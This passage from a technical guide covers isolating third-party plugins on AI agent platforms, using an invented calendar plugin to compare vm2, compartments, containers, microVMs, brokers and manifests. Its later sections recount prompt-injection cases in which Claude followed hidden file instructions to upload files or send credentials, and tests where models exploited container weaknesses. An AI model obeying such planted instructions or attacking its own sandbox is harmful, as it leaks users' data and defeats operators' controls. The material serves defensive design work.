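Another group of advisories matters more for plugins because it involves modules the host deliberately allowed. vm2 wraps these modules so that sandboxed code cannot alter them, but their functions still run with the host's authority. The cryptography and SQLite modules can load native code into the host process. The `https` module exposes the host's shared connection pool, which lets sandboxed code see the details of unrelated requests. The calendar plugin needs web access, so a builder using vm2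 might well allow `https`. The plugin could then collect the credentials the host sends to its model provider.

The fix for this class of flaw is to give the plugin a narrow function, such as one that fetches events from the calendar company, and never a whole module. This is good practice with any isolation mechanism, but it does not fix vm2's other problems. The maintainers think vm2 can suit plugin systems with vetted authors if the operator adds other layers of protection. They recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources, and plugins from a public marketplace are such code.

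### Boundaries around each package

Hardened JavaScript, which many developers still call SES (Secure ECMAScript), lets code share the connected objects but makes them harmless first. At start-up, the `lockdown` function freezes JavaScript's standard objects, so no package can replace the `push` method of arrays for everyone else. It also disables the `Function` constructor that code can reach through objects. The host can then create compartments. Code in a compartment can still evaluate strings, but the evaluated code can access only that compartment's variables.

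A plugin in a JavaScript compartment has no obvious way to read files if the host gives it no function for doing so. This protection fails if the host passes in an object that grants more power than intended. Packages that modify standard objects may break inside a compartment. The plugin also shares a thread with the host, so an endless loop in the plugin freezes the whole platform. A flaw in the JavaScript engine exposes everything in the process.

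LavaMoat, a toolkit from the makers of the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, uses these compartments to separate an application's dependencies. It puts each package in its own compartment, and a policy file lists the global variables, built-in modules and other packages that each one may use. The stronger mechanisms are poorly suited to separating packages this way. The invented host loads 600 packages into one process, and giving each its own virtual machine would be impractical. A compartment can deny the host's time-zone package access to files and the network while the rest of the host still uses both.

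Researchers have built several other systems with the same aim. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023), a paper on malicious package updates, cites BreakApp, which automatically divides an application into compartments, and a 2021 prototype that reduces what each library can read, write and execute. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) has the most thorough published measurements.

NodeShield starts with a list of an application's packages and the dependencies of each. To this it adds up to seven permissions per package, such as file access, network access, running commands and evaluating code. It works as follows:

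1. It copies the application and wraps each JavaScript file in code that enforces the policy.
2. Before any package runs, it saves private references to the sensitive functions and deletes them from the host's global environment.
3. It runs each file in its own `vm` context, which contains only the permitted global variables.
4. It checks every attempt to load another package or a built-in module against the policy.

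NodeShield relies on the module that Node.js warns about, so its second step removes the valuable things from the host's global environment instead of trying to stop packages from reaching it. A package that breaks out then finds little it can use. Cornelissen and Balliu tried 29 known breakout techniques, and only two worked. Both altered shared objects, which the design does not try to prevent, and neither gained new access. An earlier tool, Npm Dependency Guardian, let 11 through.

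NodeShield could have stopped 66 of 67 malicious samples from real attacks. The exception was the `node-ipc` package, whose harmless earlier version already used files and the network, so the malicious version needed no new permission. An attacker who took over the calendar plugin's web-request package would have the same advantage. For packages that were malicious from the first version, the result assumes that a developer reviews the requested permissions and refuses the suspicious ones. These attackers also had no reason to plan around NodeShield, so it may stop a smaller share of attacks if it becomes popular.

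| Measurement | NodeShield's result |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | 83 of 86 packages and applications worked |
| False alarms | 4.65% in harmless applications |
| Response time | Less than 1 ms slower per request |
| Throughput | Up to 11.8% lower |
| Memory | 43% to 251% higher |
| Start-up | Slowest case rose from 0.26 to 1.37 seconds |

The false-alarm figure comes from runs that exercised only about 15% of the applications' code on average, so longer use would probably produce more false alarms. The main drawback is memory use, which rose from 175 to 614 megabytes on a server with 120 dependencies. Cornelissen and Balliu link the increase to the number of dependencies, and the invented host has five times as many. Cornelissen and Balliu did not run LavaMoat, but they describe sandboxes of its kind as offering stronger protection, with slower performance, longer policies and more false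 alarms.

Both approaches must also account for packages that use one another's permissions. If the time-zone package has no file access but depends on a package that does, it can read a file by calling that package. NodeShield therefore shows the reviewer a package's permissions together with those of all its dependencies, but limits the package to its own permissions when the code runs.

### Worker threads and Node.js permissions

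A worker thread runs JavaScript alongside the main program, with its own heap, the memory where JavaScript keeps its objects. Host and worker exchange copies of data through a message channel, so code in the worker doesn't receive a host object from which it could follow the chain of constructors that defeats `vm`.

OpenWA, which connects other software to WhatsApp, runs user-installed plugins in workers. According to OpenWA's *Plugin Sandboxing*, the host checks every request to send a message or read stored data against the plugin's manifest. Each worker can use up to 256 megabytes of heap by default. If a worker exceeds the limit or gets stuck in a loop, the host can end it and keep running. Hooks also run in the worker, and the host skips any that take more than five seconds.

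But a worker can load Node.js's own file and network modules, and it runs under the same user account as the host. A malicious plugin can therefore bypass the message channel, read the user's SSH keys and send them anywhere. OpenWA's developers acknowledge this and advise people to install only plugins they trust. They also say the worker protects the host's integrity, which is true of objects in memory, but a plugin with write access could still alter the host's program files on disk. OpenWA's container image, rather than the worker, prevents this by making the file system read-only.

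Node.js's permission model, enabled with the `--permission` flag, restricts a process's access to files, the network, other programs, worker threads, native add-ons and the debugger. An audit mode reports violations without blocking them, which helps show what access a plugin needs, such as a single folder for the calendar plugin. The process can also give up permissions after start-up, for example once it has read its settings, but files and connections that are already open stay open.

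The permission model remains a seat belt for trusted code, and Node.js' *Security Model Strategy* states plainly that Node.js does not provide a sandbox. The permission documentation from Node.js lists several gaps that a malicious plugin could use:

- A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can lead out of a permitted folder.
- Files that the process already has open are not subject to the checks, and the SQLite module may reach files by another route.
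- A worker thread started with its own list of flags does not inherit the permission settings.
- A process with no permissions at all can make another Node.js process under the same user account open its debugger.

The last gap is a particular problem for a plugin sandbox, because the other process could be the host. Running the plugin under a separate user account closes it. The flag is still worth setting on a plugin's process, since it catches mistakes and is easy to try, but it should be used inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. Deno, the rival to Node.js, also denies programs file, network and environment access by default and makes them ask for it.

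### Isolates and WebAssembly

An isolate is an independent instance of V8 with its own heap. Node.js worker threads also use isolates, but Node.js adds its file and network modules to them. A builder who creates a bare isolate can leave those modules out, so the plugin starts with only the functions the host supplies. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) notes that Cloudflare runs its customers' code in V8 isolates and increasingly in WebAssembly.

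For Node.js, the usual library is `isolated-vm`. vm2's maintainers describe `isolated-vm` as fast but in maintenance mode, with a V8 engine that has to be updated by hand. Delayed updates are a serious problem because V8 is large and complicated, and a memory error in it can let code read or change the rest of the process, including the host's keys. The other typical escape route is a carelessly written function that the host supplies. Running isolates in a process that holds no credentials limits the damage from both kinds of escape.

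The drawback is compatibility. A bare isolate has no `require` function and no Node.js modules, so the calendar plugin's author would have to bundle all 40 packages into one file and replace any that open files or connections. That may be reasonable for a small plugin that mostly rearranges data.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from languages such as Rust and C. The runtime prevents a WebAssembly module from reading or writing outside its own block of memory. The module can call only the functions that the host has given it. It has no file access by default because the format has no built-in way to open a file.

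IronClaw uses WebAssembly to isolate the tools it calls directly. Pirch and colleagues report that its core is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and that its permission system has only four settings, one of which covers reading the workspace. The calendar plugin could fit this model, but a plugin written in JavaScript would need either a rewrite or a JavaScript engine that runs as WebAssembly.

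A WebAssembly sandbox depends on the compiler that turns the module into machine instructions. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two critical flaws in the compiler of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime. One affected only ARM64 processors, so a builder who had tested the sandbox on an Intel machine could have missed it. Updates fixed both. As with isolates, it's safer to run WebAssembly in a process that contains nothing valuable.

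### Processes restricted by the operating system

When a plugin runs as a separate process, the processor keeps it out of the host's memory. To open a file or a connection, the plugin must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel can check every request, so this design comes much closer to Anderson's reference monitor than anything inside a JavaScript process.

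A new process under the user's own account can still read all the user's files. Linux has several features that narrow this:

- **Namespaces** give a process its own view of files, other processes and the network. A folder that isn't in the view does not exist for the plugin.
- **Seccomp** limits which system calls a process can make. It cannot tell one file path from another, so it complements the other two.
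- **Landlock** lets a process permanently give up access to files and folders before it runs code that it doesn't trust.

Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them. The equivalent on a Mac is Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted actions. Neither can filter traffic by domain name well enough to limit the calendar plugin to one company's servers, so the plugin's traffic has to pass through a proxy that the host controls.

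The overhead is modest. In Cornelissen and Balliu's tests on a desktop computer, the smallest command-line tools started, ran and finished in about 40 milliseconds under ordinary Node.js. Simple web servers used between 175 and 257 megabytes of memory, which is probably more than most plugins need. The host and the plugin also have to convert data into messages, so a plugin that makes thousands of small calls will feel slower.

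The code editor Zed confines its agent's terminal commands with Seatbelt on Macs and Bubblewrap on Linux, and its developers describe an attack they had to defend against. The agent asks for write access to a folder, and the user approves. Before the sandbox starts, another command replaces that folder with a symbolic link to the user's home folder, so the sandbox gives write access to the home folder instead. The gap may last only a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Zed detects the swap and refuses to run the command. The same flaw can occur whenever a program checks a path by name and later opens it by name, and the general fix is to make sure the folder it opens is the one it checked.

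Files can also carry an attack out of the sandbox without breaking it. If a confined agent can write to a programming project, it can change a build script that the user then runs in an ordinary terminal. Zed blocks writes to the `.git` folder because version-control hooks stored there run outside the sandbox. For the same reason, the calendar plugin's folder should contain only data, and no other program should run anything from it.

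### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container uses the same kernel features as a restricted process and adds a packaged file system, so the plugin can have its own versions of Node.js and its libraries. It still shares the host's kernel, so it isolates the plugin better than a carefully restricted process only if its settings are stricter.

OpenClaw has sensible default settings for Docker and Podman, the two container systems it supports. The container has no network connection and a read-only system folder, and it runs under an ordinary user account without administrator privileges. When an operator makes a host folder available inside the container, OpenClaw checks the path as written and again after following any links. Operators can relax the list of permitted folders, but they cannot switch off the list of forbidden credential and system paths. These settings would suit the calendar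 plugin once the operator allowed it to connect to the calendar company. At present they apply only to the agent's commands, because OpenClaw's plugins run inside the host.

Container escapes often come from overly permissive settings, such as access to the program that controls all the containers, but they also come from flaws in the software that starts containers. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw in runc, which many agent sandboxes rely on. While starting a container, runc left a host folder open, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. The same review covers SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable AI models found and exploited known container weaknesses. Since an agent may be manipulated into attacking its own sandbox, builders shouldn't count on an obscure mistake staying unnoticed.

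gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. It runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so a flaw in the real kernel is much harder to reach. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few don't run at all. vm2's maintainers put gVisor in the same group as containers and virtual machines, which they rate as slow to start and heavy on resources, though the differences within that group are large.

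A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor separates its memory from the host's, and a program called a hypervisor manages what little they share. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the microVM still has to break the hypervisor to reach the host. Firecracker, a common choice for running agents' code, relies on KVM, the hypervisor layer in Linux.

Even this boundary failed in October 2026. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, had gone from inside a virtual machine to full control of its host. Vercel's chief executive confirmed the KVM flaw, for which the company's bounty programme reportedly paid $50,000. As of 5 October, Vercel had not said which kernel versions were affected. MicroVMs are still a stronger boundary than vm2, but the flaw means that a company running strangers'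 plugins on shared machines should keep valuable secrets off those machines.

### Osaurus and its two sandboxes

Osaurus, a Mac application for running agents, uses both a virtual machine and Seatbelt, and its *Sandbox Internals* details the differences. On macOS 26 and later, agents' code runs in a Linux virtual machine. The first start takes about a minute because Osaurus downloads the system, and later starts take seconds. The machine gets two processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory by default, plus 8 gibibytes of disk space. Ten such machines, one per plugin, could use 20 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why all agents share one.

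Inside the virtual machine, each agent has its own Linux user account, so one agent can't normally read another's files. Plugins within the same agent don't have this protection from each other because they share an account. Each plugin reports its own name when it asks the host for settings or secrets, so a malicious plugin could give the calendar plugin's name and ask for its token. The Osaurus developers say the name is not a security boundary, and a user who wants one has to put the plugins in separate agents.

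On older versions of macOS, Osaurus automatically switches to Seatbelt, which starts instantly and needs no download. Seatbelt mainly restricts writing, so commands can still read the Mac's files. It can only allow or block all network access, so if the user has set a list of permitted domains, Osaurus blocks everything.

That response is safe, but it stops the calendar plugin from working on an older Mac, because the plugin needs access to one domain. The user's obvious fix is to remove the domain list and allow the whole network. The plugin can then read any file that Seatbelt leaves open and send it anywhere, although the settings screen still shows a sandbox. A platform that falls back to a weaker mechanism should tell the user exactly which protections are gone. Osaurus also can't sandbox MCP servers on these Macs, so they have to run on the host, and what the sandbox covers therefore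 depends on the operating system version.

### Moving the boundary outward

The plugin sandboxes discussed so far all leave the host and its packages outside. NVIDIA's NemoClaw puts the whole agent inside. It runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in a container where the agent can't change system programs or its own configuration. A gateway controls network connections and calls to the model, and keeps credentials where the agent can't read them directly.

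Running the whole agent in a container covers more than a plugin sandbox does. In the inventory of the calendar plugin, the sandbox covered two of nine rows. The container encloses the host's 600 packages, along with hooks, skill scripts and anything the host passes to `eval`. It also encloses lifecycle scripts if packages are installed inside it. A builder doesn't have to predict which of these an attacker will use.

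When the agent and its plugins share one container, a malicious plugin is no longer separated from the agent, its conversations, its memory or the other plugins. If the host keeps its keys in environment variables inside the container, the plugin may be able to read those too. NemoClaw avoids this by keeping credentials outside the container, but a plugin that controls the agent can still make the agent use them.

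Pirch and colleagues tested the consequences on four agents. The fourth, Nanobot, is deliberately small, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and they tested it with its optional sandbox switched on. The table shows how many attacks succeeded. Some attacks didn't apply to every agent.

| Type of attack | Number tried | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
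| Injecting commands or downloading code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills or memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching protected files, settings or secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacting outsiders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs or audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

NemoClaw's container stopped the attempts to read environment variables, collect credentials and overwrite the agent's program. It did not isolate users or skills from one another, and all five attacks that exploited this succeeded. In one, a malicious skill read another skill's private log. In another, a tool wrote directly into the agent's memory. IronClaw did better against several groups of attacks, partly because it lacks some of the features that the attacks use.

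The totals don't rank overall safety. Pirch and colleagues chose each attack to test a particular protection, and counted it as successful if it worked once in three attempts. They mostly used the recommended default settings, so OpenClaw ran without its sandbox. But the pattern for NemoClaw is expected from its design, since an isolation boundary around the whole agent cannot separate the components inside it.

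A builder can use an inner boundary to isolate each plugin from the host and from other plugins, and an outer one to limit what a compromised host can reach on the machine. The added overhead may be tolerable. Rashidi reports that IsolateGPT, a research system that separates an agent's third-party components from one another, added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries. The outer boundary is much easier to add to an existing platform than the inner one, so it is a sensible first step when plugins still run in the host process.

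### A decision for the calendar plugin

The calendar plugin comes from a stranger, includes 40 packages and needs access to one folder and one domain. It makes only a few calls at a time, so the delay in sending messages between processes hardly matters. On a personal computer, the best fit is a separate process under its own user account, with kernel restrictions on files and a proxy for the one domain. Node.js's permission flag can add another layer. The whole host should also run in a container, because the host's own 600 packages are outside the plugin's sandbox. A company that runs plugins for many customers on shared machines has more to lose from a kernel flaw and should use a microVM for each customer.

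| Option | Can it hold the plugin to one folder and one domain? | Do the 40 packages run unchanged? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vm` or vm2 | Not against malicious code | Mostly | Reject |
| Hardened compartment | Yes, if the host supplies only narrow functions | Mostly | Use inside the host to separate its own packages |
| Worker thread | No | Yes | Reject as the only boundary |
| V8 isolate | Yes, through functions supplied by the host | Only those that need no Node.js modules | Consider for a small plugin, in a process without secrets |
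| WebAssembly | Yes, through functions supplied by the host | No | Consider if the author is willing to rewrite the plugin |
| Restricted process | Yes, with a proxy for the domain | Yes | **Choose on a personal computer** |
| Container for the plugin | Yes, with a proxy for the domain | Yes | Choose if the platform already uses containers |
| gVisor | Yes, with a proxy for the domain | Usually | Choose if a shared kernel is too risky and microVMs are unavailable |
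| MicroVM | Yes, with a proxy for the domain | Yes | **Choose for many customers on shared machines** |
| Container around the whole agent | No, the plugin gets whatever the agent can reach | Yes | Add as a second boundary |

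## Setting permissions and the calls a plugin may make

A restricted process keeps the calendar plugin away from the host's memory and the user's files, but the host still has to handle the calls it allows the plugin to make. The code that handles them runs with the host's authority, so a carelessly designed call can give the plugin access that the restricted process was meant to deny.

EmDash, a content management system for websites, documents its plugin calls in unusual detail. It runs third-party plugins in a sandbox, and those plugins can offer MCP tools to agents, though EmDash itself isn't an agent platform. Its maker, the network company Cloudflare, released the first stable version on 28 September (*EmDash 1.0*, 2026).

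### One call from plugin to result

Until now, the invented calendar plugin has held the user's access token for the calendar company. It is safer to keep the token in the broker. When the user types "Move Thursday's review to Friday at ten", the model calls the plugin's event-changing tool, and the plugin sends the broker a message:

```
{ "call": "events.move", "event": "e218", "start": "2026-12-11T10:00" }
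```

The broker then takes these steps:

1. It reads the message as plain data. Text and numbers can cross the boundary, but functions and host objects can't, which rules out the kind of escape that defeats `vm`.
2. It identifies the plugin from the connection that carried the message and ignores any name in the message itself.
3. It validates the arguments. The call must exist, the event number must have the right form, the date must be real and there must be no extra fields.
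4. It confirms that the plugin's approved permissions include `events.move`.
5. It adds the user's token and sends the request to the calendar company.
6. It returns the event's title and new time, and drops the rest of the company's reply, such as guests' addresses and session cookies.

EmDash works similarly. EmDash's *Plugin Sandbox* describes a `ctx` object whose methods pass each request to a "bridge", EmDash's name for its broker. The bridge checks the plugin's permissions and then performs the database operation. A plugin cannot bypass the bridge because it has no database connection of its own.

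The second step is easy to get wrong, as the self-reported plugin names in Osaurus show. On Node.js servers, EmDash avoids this by giving each plugin a separate authentication token that encodes its permissions, which the host validates on every call. A contributor's code change, BenjaminPrice's *feat* (2026), added the Node.js sandbox in May.

### A manifest for the calendar plugin

The broker needs a list of permissions to check against. This short manifest would cover the calendar plugin:

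```
{
  "id": "calendar-helper",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "permissions": ["events.read", "events.move",
                  "files.exports", "network.fetch"],
  "allowedHosts": ["api.calendar.example"]
}
```

| Entry | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `id` and `version` | Nothing. They tell the host which plugin and release the manifest describes |
| `events.read` | Reading the events in the user's calendar |
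| `events.move` | Changing an event's time, but not its guests or text |
| `files.exports` | Reading and writing files in the exports folder |
| `network.fetch` | Sending web requests through the broker, here to download lists of public holidays |
| `allowedHosts` | Nothing by itself. It limits those requests to one domain |

The broker refuses everything else. Under this rule, called default denial, a permission the author forgets to declare breaks a feature instead of exposing data. In EmDash's *The plugin manifest*, the fields for capabilities, domains and storage all default to empty, and a misspelt field name is an error. An author who asks for network access must either list the domains or request a separate permission for unrestricted access, so leaving the list blank doesn't grant access to every domain.

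Owncast's *Plugin Permissions* describes similar rules for a live-streaming server. When an Owncast plugin tries to read something without permission, the host logs the refusal and returns an empty or zero value. For a calendar, an explicit error is safer, because a model that receives an empty list of events will probably tell the user that the day is free.

A manifest limits a plugin only if the host enforces it. In EmDash's trusted mode, plugins run inside the main process and the manifest is only documentation. If the sandbox is unavailable, EmDash skips sandboxed plugins at start-up, but an operator can get them working by moving them to the trusted list, which also lets them read the host's environment variables.

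Skills have this problem too. A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use in the `allowed-tools` field. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Claude Code applies this list when it authorises tool calls, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it.

### Approval before installation and after updates

EmDash shows the administrator a plugin's permissions and asks for approval before installing it. Zorz (2026) notes in *Cloudflare's EmDash 1.0 makes sandboxed plugins ask for access first* that version 1.0 combines this approval with signed releases. If an update needs more permissions, EmDash shows the difference and waits for new approval. According to a later guide for plugin authors, republished as Tessl's *Creating EmDash plugins*, EmDash also requires approval when an update adds MCP tools or opens part of the plugin to the public internet.

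Owncast keeps the old version of a plugin running while the new one waits for approval. This is sensible, because an administrator whose plugin has stopped working has a strong reason to approve the update without reading it. Owncast also refuses to load a built plugin that requests more permissions than its manifest lists.

The host must not run anything from a plugin before approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerability reports about code that Claude Code ran too early. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a hook from a project folder's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration.

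Re-approval catches only updates that add permissions. The malicious version of `node-ipc` needed no new ones, so this kind of check would have let it through.

### File paths and domains

Suppose the plugin puts a symbolic link named `week50.ics` in its exports folder, then asks to write to that file. If the link points to the user's SSH settings, a broker that checks only the text of the path will overwrite them. Anthropic warns that software must resolve links before it validates a path. The broker should confirm that the real location is inside the exports folder, then open exactly the file it checked to prevent the kind of swap that Zed guards against. It should also compare whole folder names, because `/data/exports-old` begins with the same characters as `/data/exports`.

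Narrower calls leave the platform less to check. Owncast converts absolute paths and `../` into locations inside the plugin's own folder, and keeps each plugin's database in a neighbouring folder that file calls cannot reach. The calendar broker could accept only file names without slashes. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can be allowed to read and write files in a folder without being allowed to delete them.

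Before sending a web request, the broker checks its domain against the approved list. Both EmDash and Owncast accept patterns such as `*.cdn.example.com`, which covers every subdomain of `cdn.example.com`. Such a pattern is risky if the domain's owner lets customers create subdomains, because an attacker could create one.

### The confused deputy

A broker can pass all these checks and still do harm as a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged requester tricks into misusing its authority. The plugin makes a permitted request, and the broker carries it out using access that the plugin lacks.

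For example, the plugin asks the broker to fetch a page from the calendar company. The domain is on the list, but the page redirects to an address inside the host's network, where a cloud service provides credentials to the machine. The plugin can't reach that address directly, but the broker can, and if it follows the redirect, it returns the credentials to the plugin.

EmDash's Node.js sandbox checks the domain again at every redirect and follows at most five redirects. It blocks private network addresses and the services that provide cloud credentials. When a redirect leads to a different site, it removes any credentials from the request.

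The problem can also arise without a redirect. Suppose a company runs one host for all its staff, and the broker uses a single administrator account for every calendar. A plugin working for one employee could send `events.move` with the ID of another employee's event. If the broker checks only whether the plugin may move events, it will move the wrong person's meeting. If the broker instead uses a token that covers only the current user's calendar, the calendar provider will refuse the request.

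The agent can also become a confused deputy, because misleading text in a plugin's result can influence the model just as a malicious skill's instructions do. The broker can limit the result's length and fields, but it can't reliably predict how the model will act on text such as a meeting title.

### Limits on time, memory and calls

A permitted call can still use too much of the machine. EmDash sets these default limits for each invocation, meaning each time it runs one of a plugin's functions:

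| Resource | Default limit | On Cloudflare | On Node.js |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 50 ms | Cloudflare stops the plugin | Not enforced |
| Subrequests | 10 | Cloudflare stops the plugin | Not enforced |
| Elapsed time | 30 seconds | EmDash stops waiting | EmDash stops waiting |
| Memory | About 128 MB | The JavaScript engine enforces it | Not enforced |

A subrequest is a request that the plugin sends while handling an invocation. Processor time and elapsed time need separate limits because a plugin that waits four seconds for the calendar company uses almost no processor time. When the elapsed-time limit is reached, EmDash stops waiting, but this does not by itself stop the plugin's code, so on Node.js an endless loop may keep a processor core busy. Builders on Node.js should also use the operating system to limit the plugin's process.

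These figures would suit small calendar tasks, but a plugin that downloads a year of events with one request per month would exceed the limit of ten. The host can also set tighter limits for a particular call. The example in Cloudflare's *Custom resource limits* allows 10 ms and five subrequests, and if two limits are set, the lower one applies.

A limit on the number of calls does not limit how much each call can change. The May change to EmDash also added batch calls that can create, update or delete up to 100 items at once. If the calendar broker offered batch calls, it would need to cap the number of events a plugin can move as well as the number of calls. Stored data needs a cap too. Owncast allows each plugin 256 MiB of files and a 128 MiB database.

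### Why permission to run `node` is so broad

Some platforms let plugins start other programs. Ollama Code's *Plugin Security Sandbox* sets out three levels of trust for plugins of that coding agent:

| | Untrusted | Trusted | Built-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the project, write to a temporary folder | Whole project and the settings folder | All |
| Network | GitHub and npm | All domains | All |
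| Commands | None | `npm`, `node` and `git` | All |
| Environment variables | Four basic ones | All | All |
| Time and memory | 15 seconds, 50 MB | 30 seconds, 100 MB | 60 seconds, no memory limit |

The trusted level gives a plugin close to full access. A plugin that may run `node` can pass it any JavaScript, and that code can open files and start other programs. A broker that forbids `rm` but permits `node` therefore doesn't prevent the plugin from deleting files. `npm` runs a project's own scripts on request, even in version 12. `git` runs hooks stored in a repository, and its settings can name other programs to start.

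The platform can run these commands inside the plugin's own operating-system sandbox, so that every program they start has the same limits. Or the broker can offer a narrow function, such as one that returns the current branch name, which uses fixed arguments and runs in a repository whose hooks and settings the plugin can't change.

Ollama Code's trusted plugins can read every environment variable and contact every domain, so they could steal keys without running any commands. A code example in the documentation marks plugins from npm as untrusted and all others as trusted, which would include a plugin from an unknown website. The documentation also describes checks such as `canReadFile` but doesn't name a mechanism that forces plugin code to use them. Without one, a plugin running in the host's process could call Node.js's file module directly.

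### What a permitted plugin can still do

In *Introducing EmDash*, Taylor and Kane promise a "strict guarantee" that a plugin can perform only the actions it declares. Their example is a plugin that emails the editors when someone publishes a post. It can read content and send email, and it has no network access. But the plugin's code chooses the recipient, so a malicious version could email the site's content to the plugin's author without breaking the guarantee.

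Taylor and Kane also argue that a site can trust a sandboxed plugin without seeing its code. EmDash's own *Capabilities and security* documentation is more cautious, explaining that a plugin with permission to write content can edit any content, and that only a review can check what the plugin does with its permissions.

The calendar plugin's manifest has the same weakness. It lets the plugin read the calendar and contact one domain, which belongs to the calendar company. An attacker can open an account with that company, put that account's key in the plugin and upload the user's events to it. The company already has the user's events, but the upload lets the attacker read them too.

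An outside researcher reported this kind of flaw in Claude Cowork. Its network rules allowed requests to Anthropic's servers, which it needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list.

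Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function there. It notes that gVisor and the hypervisor had been dependable, but the proxy it wrote had failed. A plugin broker is also likely to be new code written for one platform, so it deserves at least as much review as the isolation mechanism.

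The calendar broker could similarly reject any key that the plugin supplies. A better solution is to remove `network.fetch` from the manifest and add a call that downloads public holidays and accepts only a country and a year. The plugin could still put private details in its answers or exported files, but it could no longer upload them itself.

### Proposals to tie permissions to declared behaviour

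Some researchers want the host to hold a plugin to its stated behaviour as well as its access permissions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this Tool Integrity in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. A plugin, skill or script must keep to its declared interface and documented behaviour, and the system must prevent hidden side effects. Under this rule, the original calendar plugin could download holidays from the approved domain but could not upload events to it.

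Their paper is a position paper, so they did not build or measure such a system. They rate five existing defences for OpenClaw, including NemoClaw and IronClaw, as giving only partial Tool Integrity, because a sandbox can't prevent misuse of the access it grants. They respond to the objection that the standard is too strict for practical systems by saying it is a target for measuring defences. That is reasonable, but a plugin's description is rarely precise enough for software to enforce. They suggest running tools in a monitored environment and comparing the tools' behaviour with their declarations, though a plugin that delays its malicious behaviour could still evade this.

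*Towards Secure Agent Skills* proposes capability-tiered sandboxing, in which the host confines a skill according to its declared needs. A skill that declares no network use would get no network access. The paper also suggests tying approval to a hash of the skill's contents, so that any change requires new approval. Since this would interrupt every update, the host could instead ask again only when a change is large enough. None of these proposals has a working implementation.

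A content hash also can't detect changes to content that a skill loads from outside its own files. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a skill that loaded its harmful instructions from an outside web page. They could change the page without changing the skill's files, so the hash would have stayed the same.

Two frameworks enforce permissions while the agent is running. *SkillGuard* (2026) gives each skill a manifest and translates every tool call into a standard permission, so the same policy can work on different platforms. *SkillScope* (2026) restricts actions that are outside the scope of the user's current request or unnecessary for it. Such a system could let the calendar plugin read events when the user wants to move a meeting, but not when the user asks about the weather. It is difficult to decide which actions are necessary, and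 a mistake can block useful work or permit an attack.

Models do not yet set permissions reliably. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a test in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they didn't need. It also cites ClawArena-Team, which found that models tend to give their subagents too much access to the workspace.

### How narrow should permissions be?

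Narrow permissions leave less room for misuse, but a long list of them may encourage people to approve everything. EmDash's page on capabilities lists 11, while the later guide for authors lists 27. One useful addition separates publishing from writing, so an administrator can let a plugin prepare posts without letting it publish them.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention as prompts accumulated. A sandbox that confined writing to the workspace and blocked the network by default reduced prompts by 84%. Fatigue should be less severe with plugin permissions, which users usually decide on once, at installation, rather than for each action.

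Approval also fails when someone has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this.

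Limits that are too tight can lead authors to write plugins that run outside the sandbox. EmDash's sandboxed plugins can't supply their own React components for the administration pages, so an author who needs them has to write a native plugin, which runs with the whole site's authority. EmDash reduces the danger by barring native plugins from its registry.

The user can approve the calendar plugin once, at installation, to read events, move them and write exports. The broker can then handle those calls without further prompts. If a later version needs to delete events or invite people, the host should request new approval and then have the user confirm each deletion or invitation, showing the event's name and the exact change.

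## Compromised npm packages: how they get past the sandbox, and what reduces the risk

The calendar broker can check every call the plugin makes, but not what the host's 600 packages do in the same process. An attacker who takes over one of those packages does not need to escape the plugin sandbox. Several recent attacks would have done their damage before a plugin sandbox had started.

### The moments at which a package can act

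| Moment | What happens | What a malicious package can do | Plugin sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The plugin's author, or a build server, installs packages and assembles a release | Steal publishing tokens or add code to the release | Not yet running |
| Resolution | npm picks a version of every package | Get picked, through a new version or a misleading name | Not yet running |
| Installation | npm downloads the packages and may run their lifecycle scripts | Run a program as the user | Not yet running |
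| Import by the host | The host loads its 600 packages | Use the host's keys, files and network access | Bypassed |
| Import by the plugin | The plugin loads its 40 packages | Use one folder and one domain | **Applies** |
| Update | npm repeats resolution and installation | Any of the above, in software the user already trusts | Applies only when the plugin loads the new version |

A builder can isolate installation separately, as suggested earlier, but import by the host is harder to deal with.

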